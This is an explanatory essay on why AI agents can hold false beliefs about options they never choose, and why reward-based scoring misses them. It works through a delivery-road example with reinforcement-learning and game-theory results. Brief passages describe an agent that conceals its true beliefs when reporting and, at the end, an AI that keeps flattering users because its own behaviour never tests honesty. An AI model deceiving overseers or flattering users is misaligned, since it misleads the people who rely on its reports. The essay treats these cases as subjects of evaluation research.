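# False beliefs that do not affect an AI's choices, and why outcome-based evaluation misses them

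## What does it mean for an AI to be wrong without acting wrongly?

An inert false belief is a mistaken belief that changes none of an AI agent's choices in its present environment. An agent here is any AI system that picks among options, such as delivery routes, moves in a game or answers to a question. Such a system can misjudge every option it rejects and still get the best available result, as long as it picks the best option. Its misjudgements don't affect its results until the environment changes and a rejected option starts to matter.

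For example, a delivery agent might drive from a depot to the same customer every morning by road A, B or C. Each trip earns a reward that depends on the road.

| Road | True value | Value the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes road A every morning and earns 10, the most that any driver could earn. When A closes, the agent switches to C, which it ranks second, and earns 2. Road B would have earned it 6, so it now earns 4 less than it could on every trip. The closure changed nothing inside the agent, which had wrongly ranked C above B all along.

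### Policies, values and regret

The standard vocabulary for this situation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation; the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a function from the agent's internal state to an action. The delivery agent's policy is "take the open road with the highest value estimate". A *value estimate*, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting by its policy afterwards. The true quantity behind the estimate has a precise definition, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives in a form that amounts to this:

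$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{later rewards under policy } \pi \mid s, a\right]$$

The formula fixes the first action and uses the policy π to choose the later ones, so Q has a definite value even for an action the policy never picks. Road B is worth 6 even if the agent never drives down it, so the agent's estimate of 1 is wrong.

*Regret* is how much less an agent gets than the best available choice would have given. The delivery agent's regret is 0 while A is open and 4 per trip once it closes. *Outcome-based evaluation* scores an AI only by the results of its actions, such as reward, win rate or correct answers. A tester who logs a thousand mornings on A records zero regret each time, and would record the same for an agent that knew all three roads perfectly.

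The closure of A is an example of an *environment shift*: a change in which options are available, what they lead to, or which results earn reward. A shift can be much milder than a closure. Suppose roadworks lower the value of A from 10 to some number v, and the agent correctly learns v. Its regret per trip is then

$$\text{regret}(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \ge 6 \\ 6 - v & \text{if } 5 < v < 6 \\ 4 & \text{if } v < 5 \end{cases}$$

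As long as v is at least 6, the agent's errors cause no loss, because A is still the best road. Between 6 and 5, the agent stays on A when it should move to B, and the loss rises towards 1 as v falls. Just below 5, the agent switches to C and the loss jumps to 4. A tester who makes A only moderately worse, say v = 7, sees another perfect score.

### What "belief" means for a machine

When we say that the agent *believes* B is worth 1, the word has connotations that may not fit a machine. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) offers a definition that avoids most of them. The paper represents the agent's decision-making by a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is a function of some of the others and of hidden random factors. The variables include the agent's decision, the information it has when deciding, and the payoff. An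 AI belief is then a probabilistic statement derived from this model, such as "the agent is 80 per cent confident that decision d will lead to outcome y".

This definition requires the model to track how the agent decides, but makes no claim about the agent's inner workings. Bellot and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates *as if* it believes that lower temperatures make food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can anticipate how it might act as the climate changes.

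In the same framework, an agent has a false belief about a decision d if the real distribution of outcomes after d, $P_d$, differs from the distribution in the agent's model, $\hat{P}_d$. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* in an environment if the two distributions match for every decision open to it. The delivery agent's distributions match for A but not for B or C. Bellot and colleagues remark that grounding might be a reasonable assumption for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment. That seems too generous for an agent that settled on A early, since most of its training would then concern one road.

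We can test whether it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they gave a model 16 different prompts, some to elicit a probability and others a decision. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-back responses. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-back responses correctly in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The results were much lower for weaker models.

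This is decent evidence that strong models act on something worth calling a belief, at least in one-shot decisions, though the belief may not be stable. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave for that case depended on which reasoning text preceded the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that language models' beliefs change easily with context, and that the models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So "the model believes B is worth 1" often means only that the model believes it in this context.

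### Is a belief that changes nothing still a belief?

The account so far does not explain why we should credit the delivery agent with the values 10, 1 and 5 rather than 10, 6 and 2. The model in Bellot and colleagues' definition has to track the agent's behaviour, and while A stays open, both sets of values predict the agent's choices equally well. One could argue that a belief with no effect on behaviour is not a belief, and that the agent has no view about B until it needs one.

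The objection goes back to Charles Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), which described a belief as a habit, or rule of action, and concluded that two beliefs that produce the same rule of action are the same belief. More recently, Schwitzgebel (2017) argued in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that to believe a statement, a person must live accordingly and not just sincerely endorse it. By that standard, a language model that merely prints "road B is worth 1" has not yet shown that it believes anything about road B.

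Peirce's own essay contains the reply. He writes that a habit's identity depends on how it might lead us to act in any circumstances that could occur, "no matter how improbable they may be". The rule "take A, and if A closes take C" is therefore a different habit from "take A, and if A closes take B", even if both drivers take A for their whole careers. Peirce also describes passing the time in a railway station by comparing routes he never expects to take. He ends up with a settled view of how he would act if he had to choose, and he counts that as a belief.

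Philosophers now call this kind of view *dispositionalism*. As Schwitzgebel describes it in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief* (2006), to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act as though it were true. A disposition can exist without being displayed. Salt in a dry jar is still soluble, because it would dissolve if put in water. In the same way, the delivery agent undervalues B even on a morning when A is open, because under other conditions it would choose C over B. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies dispositionalism to AI agents and notes that some versions, which it labels "narrow", don't require conscious experience, so a machine could qualify as having beliefs through its behavioural dispositions alone.

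The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two standard objections to dispositionalism, and both apply to the roads example. The first is that people with the same belief behave differently if their other beliefs and desires differ. For example, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. This holds for the delivery agent too. If someone corrects only the agent's estimate for C after A closes, from 5 to 2, the agent still takes C because it still thinks B is worth 1. If someone instead corrects only the estimate for B, from 1 to 6, the agent switches to B. So even after the closure, the error about B alone causes the wrong choice, and the error about C makes no difference.

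The other objection is that some beliefs have hardly any connection with behaviour. The entry's example is an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A dispositionalist has to specify the conditions under which this belief would affect behaviour, and the list can get unwieldy. The difficulty is milder for the delivery agent, because the relevant condition is simply that road A closes.

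Peirce imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He asks whether it was hard, and in 1878 he answered that calling it soft would not be false, only a different way of speaking. One could ask a similar question about a delivery agent that its owners scrap before road A ever closes. Perhaps there is no fact worth arguing over in that case. But people who need to evaluate an AI system are rarely in that situation. Their agent is in service, on roads that sometimes close, and they want to know what it will do.

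More exactly, a false belief is inert *in a given environment* if replacing it with the truth, while changing nothing else in the agent, would change none of the agent's choices there. For example, the belief that B is worth 1 is inert while A is open, but makes each trip worth 4 less once A closes. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, profiled in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), called a belief a "map by which we steer". He added that no such map could be infinite, because our journey is over before we need its remoter parts. Roads B and C are the remoter parts of this agent's map, and while A is open, every trip ends before the agent consults them.

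Some philosophers do not find the original objection persuasive. On the *representational* view, a belief is something stored in the mind, such as a sentence or a map, that is ready to guide action. If the delivery agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the row for B contains the number 1 on every ordinary morning, and anyone can look it up. Neural networks have no such labeled row, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activity. A probe can find information that the network does not use, so researchers also change the activity directly and measure the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats these interventions as stronger evidence than observation alone.

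### Four things to keep apart from it

Existing taxonomies of AI errors are of limited help because most of them start from failures. For example, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by AI agents. It puts pursuing a wrong objective in one category and faulty reasoning, including reasoning from wrong beliefs, in another. A morning on road A would not be included because it is not a failed run. The differences are easier to see if we alter the delivery agent.

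An agent might have no settled view about road B. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which tracks the errors of people and language models as they learn unfamiliar games, counts a false belief about how a game works only if the player has accepted it. It records tentative guesses and admissions of not understanding a rule separately. The distinction matters when road A closes, because an agent that recognizes its own ignorance can ask for directions or try B cautiously. The distinction is less clear in simple reinforcement-learning agents. Such an agent has a value for every road, and the 1 for B may be a starting value that experience never updated. The dispositional test still counts that value as a belief if the agent would act on it as soon as A closed.

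An agent with a wrong goal can make the same choices as the original agent. Suppose it knows the true values of A, B and C, which are 10, 6 and 2, but has learned to maximise its time on main roads, which is 10 minutes on A, 1 on B and 5 on C. It takes A, and when A closes it takes C. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a capable agent pursues a stand-in for the intended goal and the two goals lead to different choices only in some situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for it by scoring agents on both goals in levels where the goals conflict. On the stand-in goal, the main-road agent does well by taking C, which earns it 5 when B would have earned it 1. The original agent does badly on its own goal when it takes C. Telling both agents that B is worth 6 also separates them, because the original agent switches to B, while the main-road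 agent already knew this and still takes C.

A third agent deliberately conceals its belief, reporting that B is worth 1 when it believes B is worth 6. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty as accurately reporting one's own beliefs, and distinguishes it from truthfulness. The original delivery agent can be honest in this sense, because when it falsely reports that B is worth 1, it is reporting what it believes. So a method that guaranteed honest answers would expose the concealing agent but leave the original agent's mistake in place. Closing A usually tells the two apart, because the concealing agent will take B unless keeping up the pretence is worth more to it than the 4 it would lose by taking C instead.

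Finally, an agent could make the right choice for a bad reason. Suppose it is correct about B and C but takes A because it believes that A runs through a fast tunnel. There is no tunnel, and A is worth 10 for some other reason. The agent's belief that A is worth 10 is true, but it lacks the justification that the traditional analysis of knowledge requires. Here the false belief is about the chosen road, and it affects the choice. If the agent would value A at only 4 without the tunnel, then learning only that there is no tunnel would make it switch to B. Someone who reads the agent's reasons for taking A also has a fair chance of noticing the mistake about the tunnel. The original agent, by contrast, could give flawless reasons for taking A without revealing whether it has B and C in the right order.

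## Why does a score based on outcomes miss errors about rejected options?

The delivery agent gets the same score as an agent that knows all three roads perfectly, and this is not a quirk of the example. It follows from how testers compute scores. The usual measure of performance is the *expected return*, the average total reward that a policy π earns in an environment M:

$$J(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \pi, M\right]$$

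Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The agent's value estimates do not appear in this formula, so they can affect J only through the policy. An agent that always takes its top-rated option uses its estimates only to identify that option. If two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, have the same top-rated option in every situation (with no ties), they produce the same policy and get the same score, even if they disagree about everything else.

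The proof covers win rates and worst cases as well as averages, because the same policy in the same environment gives every possible sequence of events the same probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for the related problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If two reward functions give the same result at one stage of a calculation, nothing computed from that result can distinguish them. The paper also shows that an optimal agent's behaviour puts almost no constraint on the rewards in states that the agent never visits. Similarly, the estimates here need to share a best option only in the situations that the agent reaches.

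### How wrong can the estimates be?

The agent's estimate for road B is 1, but the agent would still take A if the estimate were minus a million. If the estimate rose above 10, the agent would switch to B and earn 6, and the tester would record a regret of 4. An inert overestimate of B must therefore be smaller than 4, the true difference between A and B, while an inert underestimate can be any size. So a perfect score rules out large overestimates of rejected options in the situations tested, but it doesn't rule out any underestimates.

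That difference of 4 between the best and second-best roads is the *action gap*. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) introduced the idea to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the agent picks the best option. Half the gap is 2 in the roads example, and the delivery agent still chooses correctly with errors of 5 and 3, so this condition is sufficient for a good choice but not necessary.

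Farahmand illustrated the effect with an agent on a line of 500 positions and a discount factor of 0.95. Over k rounds of calculation, the largest error in the estimates shrank roughly as $0.95^k$, while the loss in performance shrank roughly as $0.95^{1.85k}$. After 50 rounds, the error would be about 8 per cent of its initial size and the loss under 1 per cent. Farahmand's theorem for problems with two actions explains why the loss shrank faster. If small gaps between the two actions' values are rare, the loss is at most proportional to $e^{1+\zeta}$, where e is the largest error and ζ is larger when small gaps are rarer. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter.

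Some learning rules are designed to push the estimated values of rejected options away from the truth. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues studied one such rule, advantage learning, in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015). At each update, the rule subtracts a fraction α of the estimated gap between an option and the best one. On the three roads with α = 0.9, the estimate for B would settle at −30 and the estimate for C at −70. The agent still takes A, and the wider gap makes a small error less likely to change that choice. They tested the rule on 60 Atari games by changing only the learning rule of DQN, a game-playing agent. The modified agent scored significantly higher on 37 games and lower on one.

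It's debatable whether −30 counts as a false belief about B. Another rule from Bellemare and colleagues also lowers the values of rejected actions, but its numbers have a sensible meaning. They estimate what happens if the agent repeats an action for as long as it stays in the same state, whereas an ordinary value estimate assumes the agent takes the action once. The researchers left open whether advantage learning has a similar interpretation. In the roads example, advantage learning still ranks B above C, so an agent trained this way would make the right choice if A closed.

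A third rule, which Bellemare and colleagues present as a curiosity, is more worrying. The "lazy" rule corrects an estimate only when the correction would affect the agent's choice. Suppose the delivery agent uses it with α = 0.6 and someone repeatedly shows it the true value of every road. The agent corrects C from 5 to 2 but leaves B at 1, because raising B to 6 would not make it choose B over A. It still ranks C above B, and takes C on the first morning that A is closed. Yet their proof that learning ends in an optimal policy applies to this rule too.

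### Why a perfect score does not bound the error

There is a guarantee in the other direction: accurate estimates do ensure a good score. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, show that if every estimate is within e of the true optimal value, then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the agent takes option b when option a is best. It must rate b at least as highly as a. Its estimate of b is at most e too high and its estimate of a is at most e too low, so b is at most 2e worse than a. The agent could lose this much at every step, for a total discounted loss of $2e + 2e\gamma + 2e\gamma^2 + \dots = 2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40e when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

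The bound does not imply that e is small when the loss is small. The delivery agent has zero loss with e = 5, and would still have zero loss if e were a million. A tester who sees a perfect score therefore learns nothing about how large e is, because e is the largest error over all options, including the rejected ones.

Singh and Yee acknowledge that calculating e requires knowing the true optimal values. They suggest replacing it with a limit based on how much the estimates change in one further round of calculation. This helps a designer who can do that calculation for every option. But for road B the calculation requires B's real reward, which an agent that never drives down B doesn't have.

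### What happens when the best option disappears

Once A closes, the loss depends on exactly the estimates that the score left unchecked. B is now the best road and the agent takes C. Write Q for true values and $\hat{Q}$ for the agent's estimates. The loss is then

$$Q(B) - Q(C) = \underbrace{Q(B) - \hat{Q}(B)}_{5} + \underbrace{\hat{Q}(B) - \hat{Q}(C)}_{-4} + \underbrace{\hat{Q}(C) - Q(C)}_{3} = 4$$

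The middle term can never be positive, because the agent chooses C only if it rates C at least as highly as B. So the loss is at most the underestimate of the better remaining road plus the overestimate of the chosen one. Here that bound is 5 + 3 = 8, and the actual loss is 4. The loss equals the bound only when the agent rates the two roads equally. The loss also can't exceed the true difference between the best and worst remaining roads, however wrong the estimates are.

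In tasks with several steps, the true values in this formula have to be the values *after* the removal, because losing an option in one place can change the values of options elsewhere. Estimates that were exactly right before the removal may be wrong afterwards. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent gets a reward of 1/2 whether it stays where it is or moves to a second place. At the second place, an action with a reward of 1 is available with probability p. Otherwise the agent gets nothing, and in both cases it then returns to the start. An agent that calculates its values as if the good action were always available will keep moving. With p = 0.2, its average reward is 0.35 per step, when it could have got 0.5 by staying.

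Boutilier and colleagues also show that when options come and go at random, an optimal policy can always take the form of a ranking for each state, from which the agent takes the highest-ranked option available. If every option is always available, only the top of each ranking affects what the agent chooses. For example, if an agent correctly ranks the best of ten roads first, it gets the same score with any of the 362,880 possible orders of the other nine.

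### Value equivalence: ignoring what planning does not use

Some researchers treat this indifference as an opportunity. Many agents learn a *model* of their environment, which predicts the reward and the next state after each action, and use it to plan. A model has limited capacity, so there is a case for spending it only on details that planning needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the *Bellman update*, the basic step in calculating values:

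$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s, \pi\right]$$

This update takes a function v that assigns values to states and calculates the value of a state s if the agent acts once by policy π, receives reward r and moves to a new state s′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If the agent only uses those policies and functions, it makes no difference which of the two models it has.

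If the only policy in the set is "take A", a model that is right about A is value equivalent to the real environment, whatever it predicts about B and C. A world with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 state-action pairs, each with its own probabilities for what happens next. A single deterministic policy uses 10 of these pairs, one per state, so the predictions for the other 20 are unconstrained. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true model is left. If there are too few policies, adding value functions cannot determine the effects of every action.

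In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict state changes as accurately as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. The researchers gathered their data by choosing actions at random, and their set of policies covered every action in every state. The models could therefore ignore irrelevant differences between states but still had to account for the consequences of rejected actions, so the results don't show that agents can safely ignore those actions.

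An agent needs information about all three roads while it is comparing them, but once it has settled on A, it no longer needs information about B or C. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that planning with a value-equivalent model is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model gives the right values for *all* deterministic policies, including those that take B or C. The paper also measures how far MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its own model, falls short of this requirement.

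### Can random choices reveal the ranking?

The proof assumes that the agent always takes its top-rated option. Some agents choose partly at random, and an observer can learn from their choices how they rate the alternatives. In the *Boltzmann* model of choice, an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β controls how strongly it favours higher values. With β = 1, the delivery agent takes C about once in 150 trials and B about once in 8,200. After enough trials, an observer could conclude that it ranks C above B. The observer could also calculate the difference between the two estimates, because the logarithm of the ratio of the frequencies is 5 − 1 = 4.

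An agent with the true values would leave a very different record, although its score would be almost the same:

| Over 10,000 trips | Agent with false beliefs | Agent with true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trips on B | 1.2 | 180 |
| Expected trips on C | 67 | 3.3 |
| Average reward per trip | 9.946 | 9.925 |

The agent with false beliefs scores slightly higher because its low estimate of B makes it choose A more often. So it is too strong to say that a tester who sees a Boltzmann agent's choices "cannot" tell the two agents apart. A tester who sees only the average reward is arguably worse off than before, because the small difference in reward favours the agent with false beliefs.

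Even a complete record of choices does not determine the agent's estimates. Adding 100 to all three estimates does not change how often the agent picks each option, and neither does doubling the estimates while halving β. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a related result for agents whose objective rewards them for keeping their choices varied. Such an agent tries every action, yet for any assignment of values to states there is a reward function that fits its behaviour, so its choices show how the options within a state compare but not how good the state is.

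The method fails completely for a deterministic agent, which takes B and C zero times in a million trips, so its choices don't show which of the two it ranks higher. It also fails for an *epsilon-greedy* agent, which usually takes its top option and occasionally picks one uniformly at random. Such an agent takes B and C equally often, whatever it believes about them. DQN acts this way in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about human judges who compare two behaviours. If the judges' errors are Boltzmann, they make more mistakes when the two behaviours are close in value, so their mistakes show how much better one is, but many other kinds of error don't show this.

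Some agents' choice frequencies also depend on more than their value estimates. As He and colleagues describe, MuZero picks an action according to how many times its search examined it. That count depends partly on the action's estimated value and partly on a separate network that guides the search toward certain actions. A rarely chosen action could therefore have a low estimated value, or the search could have barely examined it.

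Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) explains that noisy choices don't reveal preferences unless we make assumptions about the noise. Suppose an agent always values A at 10 and B at 6, while its estimate for C averages 2 but jumps to 12 one time in a hundred. The agent sometimes takes C and never takes B, although on average it values B far more. The paper shows that response times can solve this problem for human choices under certain conditions. Something similar might work for an AI that deliberates longer over close decisions, but a tester would first have to show that its deliberation time tracks the difference in value between the options.

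A further complication is that language-model agents may not act on their beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) presents a training method meant to correct this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates a decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Any of these could lead an agent to choose C over B frequently, so the paper estimates beliefs separately, from the model's internal activity and its explicit reports.

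### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Running more trials makes a score more precise, but it can't separate the two agents in the original proof, because their expected scores are exactly the same. Skalse and colleagues' results about what can be learned from behaviour already assume unlimited data. More trials do help with a Boltzmann agent if the tester records its choices, but a run of 100 mornings still has about an even chance of containing no trip on C.

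A tester needs to vary the conditions rather than repeat the same test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), following Ward and colleagues, points out that behaviour does not identify an agent's belief in a statement if the agent would respond the same way whether the statement was true or false. Every morning that A is open, the delivery agent would act the same way whether its belief about B was true or false.

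A larger test set can help if the conditions that expose the error are rare but do occur in the environment. Suppose A is closed on one morning in a thousand. The agent's error about B is then no longer inert, because it matters on the mornings when A is closed. A test of 100 mornings has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a closure, while a test of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Even so, the average regret is only 0.004 per trip, which a tester could dismiss as negligible. Scoring the closed mornings separately would show a regret of 4 on each.

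## Why does further experience leave such errors in place?

When road A closes, the delivery agent finally gets evidence about one of its mistakes, but only one. It takes C expecting 5 and earns 2, so it lowers its estimate for C to 2. It still believes that B is worth 1, so it takes C again the next morning and earns the 2 it now expects. It could go on doing this for years, earning 4 less on every trip than it would on B.

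The agent had overestimated C and underestimated B. Trying an option reveals an overestimate if the error is large enough to make the agent try it, but an underestimate makes the agent avoid the option and so get no evidence about it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes this as a general property of learners that pursue options with good estimates and avoid options with bad ones. The same can happen when a reward model scores a kind of answer too low, because training then makes that kind of answer rarer. While A is open, however, neither error gets corrected, because neither B nor C looks better to the agent than A.

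### How one bad morning can rule out the better road

Suppose a new agent chooses between two roads each morning. The main road always earns the agent 5. The back road earns it 10 on 60 per cent of mornings and 0 on the rest, an average of 6. The agent tries each road once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far, choosing the back road if the averages tie.

There is a 40 per cent chance that the first trip on the back road earns 0. The agent then rates it at 0, never returns, and loses 1 per trip on average. An agent with a luckier start can still give up later, because it leaves the back road as soon as bad mornings outnumber good ones. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. Either the first morning is bad, or it is good and the agent later falls behind by two mornings, one after the other:

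$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$$

The relevant solution is x = 2/3. So two-thirds of these agents end up on the worse road permanently.

If the odds are reversed, the back road earns 10 on only 40 per cent of mornings and is worth 4. An agent whose first trip earns 10 overestimates the road and keeps driving there, but every such agent eventually gives up, after another ten trips on average. An agent whose first trip earns 0 never takes the road again, so it will always rate the road at 0 instead of 4. That belief is inert because the main road really is better.

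If the back road earned 10 on exactly half of mornings, the two roads would be equally good, yet every agent would eventually abandon the back road. An observer might conclude that the agents dislike risk, even though they only compare averages. Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against risky and new alternatives, which may explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. They call this bias the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

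Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 6 for the back road and moves it only a tenth of the way towards each result. After one morning that earns 0, the estimate is still 5.4, so the agent tries the road again. But slow learners also persist longer with bad options, such as a road that always earns 0.

Denrell extends the argument from learners that avoid an apparently inferior option entirely to learners that only sample it less often. The Boltzmann agent from the previous section, for example, takes C far more often than B, so it will usually discover its overestimate of C long before its underestimate of B.

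### Why careful planning may not be enough

The agents so far are short-sighted, because they never consider that a trip might teach them something useful. But even an agent that plans ahead may stop experimenting before it knows the truth, as Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. He studied a seller who chooses from a fixed list of prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. This is a *bandit problem*, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the one chosen. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never fully learn the demand. Researchers call this *incomplete learning*.

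The reason is that a trial costs something now, while its benefits come later and count for less. Suppose the back road earns either 6 every morning or 0 every morning, and a single trip would reveal which. The agent gives probability q to the good case. Compared with the main road, a trial costs 5 − 6q on average that morning. With probability q, the agent then earns 1 more on every later trip, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. The trial is worthwhile only if

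$$q\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 5 - 6q$$

With γ = 0.95, this requires q to be above 20 per cent. An agent that starts at 15 per cent will never try the road, which is the right choice given its beliefs, so even if the road does earn 6, the agent will never find out. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent but doesn't remove it. When results are noisy, a run of bad luck can also push an agent below the threshold after it has started experimenting.

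Harrison and colleagues describe a different way for learning to stop. In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1. If the seller is two-thirds confident in the second formula, 1 is also the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. Half of the customers buy, as they would under either formula, so no amount of sales data at this price can show which formula is correct, and the seller keeps charging 1. It earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

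### Beliefs that nothing observed contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced the game theory concept of the same name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise.

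For example, a shopkeeper stays out of a town because she expects the established shop there to start a price war. In fact, it would share the market peacefully, and she would make a profit. Because she never opens a shop there, she never sees evidence against her belief. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept in game theory, because she could gain by opening a shop. The delivery agent is in a one-player version of the same position, both on A and later on C.

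*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) connects these "superstitions" about untried actions to economic policy. The Lucas critique is that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another. Here too, overestimates are more likely to be corrected than underestimates. A government that is too optimistic about a new policy may introduce it and discover the mistake, while one that is too pessimistic keeps the old policy and doesn't find out it was wrong.

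Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give an example of each kind. In their story of colonial India, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting this to reduce the number of snakes. Local people breed cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the number rises. The governor's model can't explain this, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty. By contrast, the members of an imaginary tribe pray before every dawn because they believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises after every prayer, as their model predicts. A model in which the sun rises anyway makes the same prediction, so only a morning without prayer could show which model is right.

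The tribe is certain of its model, so it sees no value in an experiment. Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its model may be incomplete, and so gives each action some chance of producing a surprise. The agent then values an action at a weighted average of what it guesses a surprise would be worth and what it expects if there is no surprise. This can make a neglected action attractive, but usually only if the familiar actions yield low rewards. A delivery agent that earns 10 every day on A has little reason to look for surprises on B.

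Self-confirming equilibrium allows people to believe anything about events that never happen, so it doesn't predict which beliefs they will hold. In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) measured people's beliefs about events that are rare but do happen. They asked 225 people to choose one of two boxes and then one of the two sums of money inside it, with all the amounts visible. A move is *off path* if it picks the box without the largest sum. Another 225 people predicted these choices and could win a bonus for accuracy.

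| | What people did | What the predictors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Took the smaller of two sums in a single choice | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Made an off-path move | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Increase in mistakes after an off-path move, compared with a single choice | 10.3 points | 4.3 points |

An off-path move suggests that someone is careless and so more likely than usual to make another mistake, though the chance is still only about 13 per cent. The predictors recognised this but used only about a ninth of the information in the move. More than one in eight always gave off-path moves a probability of zero. When asked to suppose that someone had made such a move, these people still did not expect more mistakes afterwards. The study concerns beliefs about other people's errors, so it is only indirect evidence about how an agent judges its own rejected options, but it shows that people can learn too little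 from an event they had ruled out, even when they have to consider it.

### When every model the agent can form is wrong

Self-confirming equilibrium assumes that the agent is right about what it observes. Some agents can't manage even that, because the truth is not among the models they are able to form. *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept from the economists Esponda and Pouzo, covers this case. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to AI. The agent settles on whichever of its models best fits the data that its own actions produce:

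$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and Q(· | a) is the true distribution of its results. Model θ predicts the distribution $Q_\theta$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly that prediction fits the truth. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice according to a model that best fits the data from that action. If the agent never takes an action, π(a) = 0, so a model can be wrong about that action without fitting the data any worse.

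Xu and colleagues use this to explain why an AI might keep flattering its users. They assume that the agent treats flattery and honesty as opposites, so if it believes users approve of flattery with probability θ, it expects them to approve of honesty with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true approval rates are 60 per cent for flattery and 80 per cent for honesty. An agent that always flatters observes 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get 40 per cent, and keeps flattering. An agent that is always honest observes 80 per cent approval and stays honest. Both behaviours are stable, although users approve of honesty more often.

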